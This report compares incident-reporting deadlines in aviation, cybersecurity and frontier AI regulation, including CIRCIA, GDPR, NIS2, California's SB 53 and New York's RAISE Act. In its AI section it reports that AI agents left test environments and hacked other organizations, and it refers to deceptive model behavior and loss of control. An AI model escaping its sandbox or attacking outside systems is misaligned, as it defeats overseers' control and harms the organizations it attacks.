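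A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs and to disclose new information that would materially alter what they have submitted. The FAA sets the time limit. This is an improvement, although a company still has to decide what is "material".

### Europe's two 72-hour limits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, design engineers, air traffic controllers and ground staff to report a listed occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. They normally report to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority or the European Aviation Safety Agency. A regulator may therefore learn of an occurrence six days after the employee did.

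The employer must also analyze the event. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it has 30 days from the employee's report to send any preliminary results and the action it plans to take. The final results are due, in principle, within three months.

| Who reports to whom | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft operator to NTSB | Accident or listed incident | Immediately | 10 days after an accident; on request after an incident |
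| Airline to FAA | Occurrence or detection of a failure | 96 hours after the reporting day ends | Promptly, when new information arrives |
| Manufacturer to FAA | Company's determination | 24 hours | No general fixed limit |
| EU aviation worker to employer | Awareness | 72 hours | None |
| EU employer to regulator | Awareness | 72 hours | 30 days and three months, if it finds a risk |

The regulation's preamble gives no reason for choosing 72 hours. It says the duty falls on individuals because front-line staff witness the events that matter for preventing accidents. Placing the duty on individuals also makes it harder for a company to keep a problem quiet. An engineer who finds a reportable defect has a personal duty to report it, and can go directly to the authority if the employer has no reporting system.

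The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) concluded that it was difficult to tell how far people and companies had met their reporting obligations, because most member states stored mandatory and voluntary reports together. Some companies were also slow to set up reporting systems, and the Commission thought this had reduced the number of reports.

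Reports to the central European database grew from just over 200,000 in 2015, when the regulation took effect, to 291,458 in 2019. But the Commission's running totals imply an average of about 310,000 a year in between, so either annual reports peaked before 2019 or the totals include older reports that arrived late.

The evidence about the later stages is slightly better. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020) found no sign that companies generally missed the 30-day limit, although many in the industry called it too short. The authorities had more trouble keeping up, and some member states said that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyze them.

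The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, according to the same review. The Commission did not attribute the whole decline to the regulation, because many other safety measures were in force at the same time and it could not separate their effects from the regulation's.

### Confidential reports and the ten-day condition

Many of the events that regulators most want to hear about are mistakes known only to the person who made them. If a pilot descends too early but no alarm sounds and no part breaks, the pilot has a strong reason to keep quiet when a report may lead to the loss of a license.

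An American crash showed how dangerous this silence can be. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

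The FAA set up a confidential reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details, warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and put many of the reports in a public database.

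A person who reports to NASA also gets limited protection. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's license. There are four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
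- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the time when they became aware of it or should have.

NASA returns a dated strip from the report form to the sender, who keeps it as proof. Nobody has to press pilots to meet this ten-day limit, because a pilot who misses it loses the protection. Companies that face a mandatory deadline have an incentive not to report, because a report may expose them to a penalty and a failure to report often goes unnoticed.

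NASA has recently received around 100,000 reports a year, far more than the American nuclear industry's 200 or so non-emergency calls, though there are also far more flights than reactors. The count doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary and pilots have more reason to report a mistake if they fear a controller noticed it.

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program under an agreement with the FAA. Employees send reports to the airline, and a committee decides whether to accept each one. The committee usually has one member each from the FAA, the airline and the union, and they must agree. If they accept the report, the employee may have to take extra training but will normally escape punishment by the FAA or the airline. The programs exclude crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety. Many airlines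 also pass these reports on to NASA, so the airlines' reports and NASA's overlap.

### Does protection bring in more reports?

The best evidence comes from Denmark. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and journalists could obtain the reports. A new law that year made reporting mandatory but confidential. It protected controllers from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, except for accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received 980 reports the following year, up from 15 the year before.

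The jump exaggerates the effect because many of the new reports concerned minor events that nobody had counted before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, a fairer comparison, rose from at most 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Greater carelessness among Danish controllers is unlikely to explain this roughly threefold increase. But the law introduced protection, confidentiality and penalties for not reporting at the same time, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

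American figures are harder to interpret. The FAA introduced a protected reporting program for its air traffic controllers between 2008 and 2010. Recorded errors rose by 53 percent from fiscal year 2009 to 2010, which the FAA attributed largely to better reporting, but the inspector general was not convinced. Recorded errors also rose by 39 percent at the FAA's high-altitude control centers, where software had detected errors automatically for years. Better reporting could hardly explain that increase, so controllers had probably made more errors as well. A regulator that relies on voluntary reports often can't tell whether an increase reflects better reporting or more errors unless it also measures errors independently.

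The European regulation offers similar protection. States may not prosecute unintentional violations that they learn of only through a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise, and employers may not use a report against the person who made it. The protection does not cover willful misconduct or severe and obvious recklessness. Someone who deliberately fails to report an event they had a duty to report can also lose it.

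The European Commission found that 11 member states had not named the body that was supposed to enforce these promises, and it began legal proceedings against them. It also found that removing names does not always hide who made a report, particularly in a small company where everyone knows who was flying that day.

### The objection that protection shields offenders

Critics say these programs let people escape punishment for breaking the rules. In 2009, the inspector general warned that employees might come to see the airline programs as an amnesty in which a report automatically reduced the penalty. The inspector general also found that the FAA gained little from the programs because it did not have enough access to the airlines' data to look for national trends.

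The usual reply is that the authorities would never have heard of most of these violations without the reports, so they would have gone unpunished anyway. This is persuasive when a report is the only evidence, but weaker when radar has already recorded the mistake and the pilot reports it to NASA on the ninth day. Even then, NASA gets the pilot's explanation of how it happened. The exclusions also answer part of the objection, since a pilot who flies drunk gets no protection by reporting it.

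Protecting companies from penalties is much harder to justify. Under a separate FAA program, an airline can avoid a fine if it promptly discloses its own violation and stops it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline had not grounded the aircraft. According to the FAA, the aircraft made 59,791 flights before Southwest discovered the missed inspections and another 1,451 in the nine days afterwards.

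Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA then proposed a $10.2 million fine in March 2008, and Southwest settled a year later for $7.5 million. Southwest was penalized for flying the aircraft. It had reported the problem promptly, and the report had nearly protected it from any penalty even though the danger continued.

Unlike a pilot who is afraid to report a mistake, an airline has records that inspectors can examine, so the FAA can discover a violation even if the airline doesn't report it. An airline also has a legal duty to inspect its aircraft and can keep earning money while it breaks that duty. Before a regulator grants a company protection for reporting a violation, it should at least check that the company has stopped the violation.

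## Where did the 72-hour rule for cyber incidents come from, and do such deadlines work?

Congress set the 72-hour deadline in 2022, after industry groups opposed a Senate bill that would have given companies only 24 hours. The deadline is part of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which also bars CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, from requiring reports any sooner. CIRCIA has no compliance record because the rule that will put it into force was not final in November 2026.

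Other cyber deadlines have been in force for years, with uneven results. American power companies had one hour to report certain attacks and reported none in 2015 or 2016, because the definition of a reportable attack was narrow. Organizations in the European Union have had 72 hours to report leaks of personal data since 2018, and regulators there have received both late reports and unnecessary ones.

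### Two attacks and two bills

In December 2020, the security company FireEye announced that intruders had broken into its network through an update to SolarWinds' network management program, Orion. The intruders, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had used the same update to enter nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The government learned of the campaign largely because FireEye chose to disclose it.

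Two months later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that information about such campaigns was scattered among companies and agencies. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) quotes his testimony to explain why the agency wants many reports: "The more dots you have, the more likely you are to see a pattern."

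In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. It told the FBI but not CISA, which heard about the attack from the FBI.

By that summer, Congress had two competing proposals. A bipartisan Senate bill would have given companies 24 hours to report and allowed fines of up to 0.5 percent of the previous year's revenue for each day of violation. A House draft would have given critical infrastructure operators three days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Incident Reporting by Industry Mandated in Draft Bill* (2021). The draft would also have barred CISA from setting a deadline shorter than 72 hours, according to The Hill's *Industry lobbies Congress to extend notification timeline after cybersecurity incidents*.

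A House subcommittee held a hearing on the draft on September 1, 2021. Banking, energy, technology and telecommunications groups largely favored the draft over the Senate's approach, CyberScoop reported. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a broadband trade association, expressed his industry's support in *Testimony of Robert Mayer* (2021).

Ron Bushar of FireEye Mandiant, the company that had exposed the SolarWinds campaign, made the main argument for a longer deadline. He told the subcommittee that companies given reasonable time to assess an attack would send fewer false alarms and fewer redundant or contradictory reports. The FDA had used much the same argument in 1985 to defend 15 working days for drug reports. It is a good reason to allow some time for checking, but not a reason to choose 72 hours over 48.

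The 72-hour deadline had precedents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives organizations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to a regulator, and American defense contractors also had 72 hours to report cyber incidents. Like Congress, the EU had debated whether to allow 24 or 72 hours. The European Commission proposed 24 hours in 2012, but the final law allowed 72.

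On September 28, 2021, Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced a bill that gave companies 72 hours to report incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments. The House sponsors formally introduced their own bill three days later (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Clarke, Thompson, Katko, Garbarino Introduce Bipartisan Cyber Incident Reporting Legislation*, 2021). Russia's invasion of Ukraine then added to fears of attacks on American infrastructure, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CIRCIA became law on March 15, 2022.

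The statute gives no reason for choosing 72 hours. It requires companies to report within that time and bars CISA from requiring a report any earlier. The NRC was able to lengthen its own deadlines once it knew which calls it acted on. But if CISA finds that 72 hours is too late to warn other victims, or too soon for companies to file useful reports, only Congress can change the deadline.

### Who must report, and which incidents count

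CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, and the final version may differ. Under the proposal, an organization in any of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors would have to report if it was too large to qualify as a small business or met a criterion specific to its sector. The commercial facilities sector includes hotels and stadiums, so the rule could cover a large hotel chain as well as power companies and hospitals.

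A company would have to report an incident that met at least one of four criteria, as Covington summarizes them:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems or data
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of its operations
- a significant compromise that came through another company, such as a cloud provider

The affected computers would not have to be critical themselves. If intruders disabled a water company's payroll system but never reached its pumps, the company might still have to report.

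The statute excludes attacks that a company orders to test its own defenses. It also excludes extortion threats, in which criminals demand money in return for not disrupting a company's systems. But if the criminals carry out the threat and cause a substantial incident, the company must report that incident.

The 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments applies even if the attack was too minor to require an incident report. CISA proposed to start the 24 hours when the company sends the money. If the payment goes through an intermediary and a bank before reaching the criminals, the 24 hours start with the first transfer. The company knows when it made that transfer but may never learn when the criminals received the money.

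The shorter limit for payments makes sense because a company does not need to investigate to know that it has paid a ransom, and investigators have a better chance of tracing the money if they start early. If a company pays before its incident report is due, it can cover both events in a single report.

### How sure must a company be?

The 72 hours start when the company "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. In its proposal, CISA acknowledged that this moment is subjective and declined to define it. Its guidance was that a company should, in most cases, need hours, not days, to form such a belief, and that technical staff, not executives, would generally make the judgment.

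Suppose a hospital's staff find at 8 a.m. on a Monday that they can't open patient files. By 2 p.m. they have ruled out a failed disk and found signs of an intruder. The report would be due by 2 p.m. on Thursday. If a ransom note had appeared in place of the files at 8 a.m., the staff would have had reason to believe at once that a cyber incident had occurred, and the report would be due by 8 a.m. on Thursday.

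Many commenters wanted the 72 hours to start only when a company had confirmed the incident. CISA rejected this and called reasonable belief "a much lower threshold". Under the commenters' approach, the hospital could have hired an outside firm, waited two weeks for its findings and still had three days to report. The FAA's deadline for manufacturers has the same weakness, as Boeing's faulty warning showed.

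Reasonable belief is a better trigger because it doesn't depend only on what the company admits it concluded. A regulator can ask whether the evidence available on a given day would have convinced a competent security team, but it needs the company's own records to answer that. CIRCIA requires companies to preserve relevant data, which should make such disputes easier to settle.

### The first report and its corrections

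CISA proposed requiring a lot of information in the first report. The company would have to describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the intruders exploited, its security measures and the damage. It would also have to provide copies of any malicious software it had found and share anything it knew about who was responsible.

Many organizations had asked CISA to require very little information at 72 hours, so that companies could concentrate on responding to the attack. CISA kept its long list of required information but would generally accept an honest "unknown at this time" in an initial report. It argued that a company should share technical details as soon as it has them, because other companies need them to protect themselves.

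The company must then update its report "promptly", which CISA takes to mean without delay or as soon as possible. It would have to send an update if it learned the missing answer to a required question, or if it learned that something it had reported was materially wrong. It could not wait until it had all the missing answers. The duty ends only when the company tells CISA that the incident is over and it has fully dealt with the damage.

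Commenters disagreed widely about the right deadline for updates. One wanted 12 hours from the discovery of new information, while another suggested a year from the incident. Requiring updates "promptly" avoids setting a number, but it will be hard to enforce. Only updates about a ransom payment would have a fixed deadline, 24 hours.

A company could also use an update to tell CISA that an incident did not meet the reporting criteria after all. This would work much like retracting a report made to the NRC, and it should make companies less afraid of reporting too soon.

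One of the less prominent questions on the proposed form could be among the most useful, because it would help CISA estimate how long intrusions go undetected across whole industries. The company would have to give the earliest date of unauthorized activity it had identified, not the date the damage became serious, and CISA could compare that with the date of discovery. If an intruder has been inside a network for eight months, the two-day difference between a 24-hour and a 72-hour reporting deadline adds little to the time they have had to do harm.

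### Protection for those who report, and few penalties for those who don't

Companies often fear that a report will help others sue or punish them. CIRCIA exempts the reports from freedom of information laws and protects companies from liability for submitting them. Reporting doesn't waive a company's legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on what a company tells CISA, although they can still use evidence from other sources. When CISA warns other companies or the public, it must remove information that identifies the victim.

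These protections are easier to justify than the one Southwest Airlines nearly obtained by disclosing its missed inspections. Southwest had broken safety rules, whereas a company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim of a crime. Its security may still have been poor, and CIRCIA doesn't excuse that, but it does prevent regulators from using the report as evidence.

CISA has limited powers against companies that fail to report, and they don't include a fine for a late report. Under the law's section on noncompliance, CISA first asks the company for information. If that fails, it can issue a subpoena, which the Attorney General can enforce in court. CISA can also start a process that could lead to the company losing its federal contracts. People who knowingly submit false information may face criminal penalties.

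State and local governments are exempt from the enforcement provisions, so CISA could not subpoena a city that failed to report an attack on its water system. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish a yearly count of its information requests, subpoenas and referrals to the Attorney General. The count will give some idea of how often companies fail to report, but it will include only the cases that CISA discovers and pursues.

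### What CISA expects to receive

CISA estimated in 2024 that its rule would cover 316,244 organizations, which would send 210,525 reports by the end of 2033. If reporting had started in 2026, as the original schedule implied, that would be about 26,000 reports a year, or about 70 a day. Each organization would report on average about once every 12 years.

The rule's estimated cost was $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. Industry's share is about $4,400 per organization. Organizations would spend the most on reading and understanding the rule, followed by preserving data. Writing the reports comes third, so a longer deadline would do little to reduce the total.

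The benefits are much harder to estimate. *CIRCIA*, a Congressional Research Service report (Jaikaran, 2024), cites an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States more than $450 billion in 2024. CISA's rule would cost about $245 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it reduced such losses by about 0.05 percent. Nobody has shown that the reports would lead to even this small reduction.

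The government would have to act on the reports quickly. CISA must share each one with the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, and other agencies that receive cyber reports must send them to CISA within the same time. CISA must also check reports of ongoing threats immediately for details that could help other companies defend themselves, and publish anonymous findings every three months. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, another agency may not hear about an attack until four days after the victim recognized it. Reports that arrive this late can still reveal a campaign that lasts for months, as the SolarWinds one did, but they are too slow for one that spreads in a weekend.

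Many organizations warned CISA that too many reports would hide the important ones. CISA replied that it was more worried about receiving too few, and that technology would help it handle large volumes. It may be right, because software can easily match reports that mention the same malicious program. But this works only if the reports contain such details, and many early ones won't. Most of the urgent drug-trial reports that the FDA's cancer office received were uninformative.

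### One attack, several reports

CISA counted more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents, and every state has its own data breach law. These rules differ in their deadlines, definitions and recipients. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, participants told a Government Accountability Office panel that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies.

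Some of these differences have good reasons. CISA observed that rules meant to protect national or economic security tend to have shorter deadlines than rules meant to protect privacy or consumers. An agency that may have to stop an attack needs to hear about it sooner than a customer who has to change a password. But each additional form takes time from the staff who are trying to stop the attack.

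CIRCIA partly addresses duplicate reporting. A company doesn't have to report to CISA if it must already send "substantially similar" information to another federal agency within a similar time. This exception applies only after CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to share the reports.

In its 2024 proposal, CISA did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. Commenters had suggested several, including the rules for credit unions, defense contractors and pipelines, and the NRC's separate rule for cyberattacks on nuclear plants.

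CISA held more public meetings in June 2026. Participants complained about duplicate reports and asked CISA to reconsider the exception, but the agency promised only to coordinate with other regulators, according to Covington. Many participants also wanted CISA to stop using an organization's size to decide whether it had to report, and several repeated the earlier complaint that the definition of an incident was too broad. CISA did not commit to narrowing who must report or what counts as an incident, but it repeatedly asked speakers for specific wording.

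Some participants also warned that CISA would hold descriptions of thousands of companies' networks, defenses and unrepaired weaknesses in one place, and that a thief who broke in could use them to plan further attacks. CISA said it was open to suggestions for reducing what companies had to submit. The risk is a strong reason to ask for less, because a report that names a weakness before the company has fixed it is useful to an attacker as well as to CISA.

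In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Companies could not check this claim because the rule's text was still secret when it went to the White House on October 1. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Wiley, 2026) listed duplication, scope, deadlines and report contents as issues companies might still want to raise with officials.

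CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing the rule, and then its own target of September 2026. A shutdown of its parent department contributed to the delay. The White House review can take up to 90 days, or until about December 30.

Meanwhile, CISA has been trying to get better information from organizations that report voluntarily. Mascellino reports that on November 9 the agency introduced a form on which they describe an attack in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of intruders' methods. If two victims choose the same terms for the same method, CISA can more easily see that their attacks may be related. It has not announced whether companies will use this form under CIRCIA.

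### How other cyber deadlines have worked

Several cyber deadlines are already in force. They range from one hour to four business days, and they have different triggers.

| Who reports to whom | What starts the clock | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies to CISA | Discovery | 1 hour |
| Power grid companies to CISA and an industry center | Company's determination that an incident is reportable | 1 hour |
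| Pipeline companies to CISA | Identification of an incident | 24 hours |
| Banks to their federal regulator | Bank's determination that an incident is reportable | 36 hours |
| EU organizations to a data protection authority | Awareness of a leak | 72 hours |
| Companies listed on US stock markets to investors, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Company's determination that an incident is material | 4 business days |

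After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration gave pipeline companies 12 hours to report cyber incidents. A year later, it extended the deadline to 24 hours.

A short deadline achieves little if the definition of a reportable attack is too narrow, as the one-hour limit for power companies shows. Until 2021, companies had to report only attacks that had compromised or disrupted a task that kept the grid reliable. They reported no such attacks in 2015 or 2016. Yet a federal team that helps victims of attacks on industrial systems counted 59 incidents in the energy sector in fiscal year 2016, and the Department of Energy received four reports under a separate rule that year.

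The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission concluded that reports under the existing threshold might understate the real threat. In July 2018, it ordered the organization that writes the grid's reliability standards to require reports of attempted attacks as well. The new standard kept the one-hour limit for successful attacks and gave companies until the end of the next day to report attempts. The 59 incidents don't prove that companies broke the old standard, because not all of them were attacks on equipment it covered. Companies probably complied with the old standard, which required them to report almost nothing.

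The closest precedent for CIRCIA's deadline is the GDPR's, which covers breaches of personal data in Europe. Fines show that some companies miss it by a wide margin. Booking.com learned on January 13, 2019 that thieves had obtained customers' data, but it did not tell the Dutch regulator until February 7. The regulator counted the report as 22 days late and fined the company €475,000.

Twitter's case was about when the 72 hours began. A software fault had made some users' private posts public. Staff at the American parent company recognized on January 3, 2019 that this might be a reportable leak, but the Irish subsidiary that was legally responsible heard about it only on January 7. It reported the next day. Ireland's regulator decided that the subsidiary should have known by January 3 and fined it €450,000. The decision was sensible, because otherwise a company could gain time by being slow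 to pass on bad news internally.

These fines are examples and don't show how common late reports are. Regulators have also received unnecessary reports. James Dipple-Johnstone, then Britain's deputy information commissioner, said in September 2018 that his office had received about 500 calls a week about data leaks since the GDPR took effect. About a third came from organizations that decided, after talking to the office's staff, that they did not have to report. Some callers had too little information, and some thought they had 72 working hours. These figures cover only the first few months, when organizations were still learning the rules, so later reports may have been better.

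A telephone line can sort out needless reports in a few minutes at little cost. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a more drastic remedy, which would require reports only when a leak was likely to create a high risk for the people affected and extend the deadline to 96 hours. The higher threshold would probably reduce the number of reports much more than the extra day would.

American banks have 36 hours to report a cyber incident to their regulator, but the rule doesn't prescribe what the report must contain. A bank can phone or email with whatever it knows, so it has little reason to delay. However, the 36 hours start only when the bank determines that the incident qualifies.

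The SEC's deadline is instead meant to inform investors. A listed company must publish a report within four business days of determining that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that determination "without unreasonable delay", but has no fixed number of days to do so. The rule took effect in December 2023, and some companies soon began filing reports before deciding whether their incidents were material. In May 2024, the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked them to use a different section of the form for such reports, because investors might otherwise mistake minor incidents for serious ones.

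The companies were understandably cautious, since filing a needless report seemed safer than missing a required one. Sponsors of drug trials have done the same for years. The SEC's response was better than discouraging early reports altogether, because companies could still publish what they knew without labeling it serious.

### Europe's three-stage answer

At 72 hours, a company often knows that it has been attacked but not how the intruders got in or what they took. The EU's second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) therefore splits the report into stages. It covers essential services such as energy, transport and health care, as well as many digital companies.

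An organization that becomes aware of a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours. It has to indicate only whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and any technical signs that could help others detect the same attack. A final report on the likely cause and the remedies is due one month after that notification. If the incident is still going on then, the organization sends a progress report instead, and sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

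The authorities, in turn, must respond within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and give advice if the organization asks for it. This gives a victim a practical reason to report early, which most American reporting rules do not provide.

Reporting in stages addresses much of Bushar's objection to a 24-hour deadline. A company doesn't need to understand an attack to report that it suspects one, and a mistaken early warning is easy to correct because it contains so few claims. The system still requires three reports for one incident, and a company that operates in several countries may have to send them to several authorities. Companies may also send more early warnings about incidents that turn out to be minor.

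There is little evidence yet of how well companies comply. EU countries had until October 17, 2024 to adopt the directive into national law, but 23 of the 27 had not fully done so when the European Commission began proceedings against them the following month.

Under CIRCIA, a company instead sends one long form within 72 hours, marks what it doesn't know and fills in the gaps later. This doesn't bring the first warning any earlier. CISA could shorten the form to make it more like Europe's second stage, but it can't add the earlier first stage because Congress prohibited it from requiring any incident report before 72 hours.

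## What reporting deadlines do AI laws already set?

California gives frontier AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027, and a European code of practice gives them 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. None of these deadlines covers a dangerous capability that a developer finds in testing before anyone is hurt.

This gap mattered in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had left test environments and hacked other organizations. California officials said OpenAI did not have to report its incident to the state, and lawyers dispute whether European law required a report.

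### California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

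The enacted California law counts the 15 days from the discovery of an incident, which can be months after the incident occurs. A September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis described the period as running from the incident.

Most of the critical safety incidents that companies must report under California's SB 53 involve harm that has already happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a loss of control over a model, but each counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, also counts. A company would therefore not have to report the theft of its best model's weights until somebody was hurt.

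The exception is dangerously deceptive behavior by a model, which a developer must report even if it injures nobody. But the requirement covers only behavior outside evaluations, as Mission Local notes, and developers look for such behavior in evaluations.

A separate duty in SB 53 comes closest to requiring reports before any harm occurs. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A company that finds a danger just after sending one summary can wait three months to report it in the next, much as a drug company can hold a known side effect for its periodic report.

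### New York: 72 hours, but not yet

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write more detailed rules.

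The 72-hour limit is less strict than it looks because, under the wording agreed in December 2025, it starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Boeing's faulty cockpit warning showed that a company can go a long time without making such a determination. California allows 15 days, but a developer there has less control over when the deadline starts.

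The report can be short. According to IRMI, an insurance reference publisher, it has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company could write that in an afternoon, but the form CISA proposed for cyber incidents would probably take longer.

### Europe: two to 15 days

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days.

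The deadlines come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights; 10 days for a death; and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The count starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

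A company therefore has twice as long to report a death as it does to report a cybersecurity breach. This makes sense if the deadlines reflect how soon an authority might have to act, since a breach may still be spreading.

According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, the company follows its first report with updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also check news reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of incidents, and let users and other outsiders report incidents to them. These duties could shorten detection lag, which neither a two-day nor a 15-day limit can do. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies also have to keep track of relevant information before an incident, because it is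 easily lost or overwritten by the time they notice one.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 distinguishes the two reporting duties. A frontier AI developer falls under Article 73 only if it supplies a high-risk system. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

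| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No, from January 1, 2027 |
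| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office | Yes, for signatories |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | National authorities | Originally due in August 2026; Commission proposed a delay |

### Where the numbers came from

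California took the idea of reporting AI incidents partly from older industries. In June 2025, experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which argued that the state should "trust but verify" what AI companies tell it. It also suggested a registry of AI incidents like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill, SB 53, and credited the experts' recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

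California's 15-day deadline matches the FDA's limit for reporting drug side effects, which the FDA adopted to fit an international standard, but this doesn't show that California borrowed the number. The deadline also matches the longest limit in the EU's AI Act, which became law a year before SB 53 and may have been the closer model.

The evidence that AI rules borrowed their deadlines from other sectors is stronger in Europe. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices generally gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a serious threat to public health. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has the same three limits, and the code of practice adds a five-day limit to them. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't prove that the drafters copied the medical device rules.

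New York's 72-hour limit matches those in CIRCIA and the EU's data protection law, but again only the number matches. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text, and the compromise used much of that text but kept several of New York's own provisions. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the 72-hour limit among the remaining differences from California's law. The negotiations explain why the two states have different limits, but not why New York's lawmakers chose 72 hours.

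### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could still cancel both state deadlines. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to override the laws.

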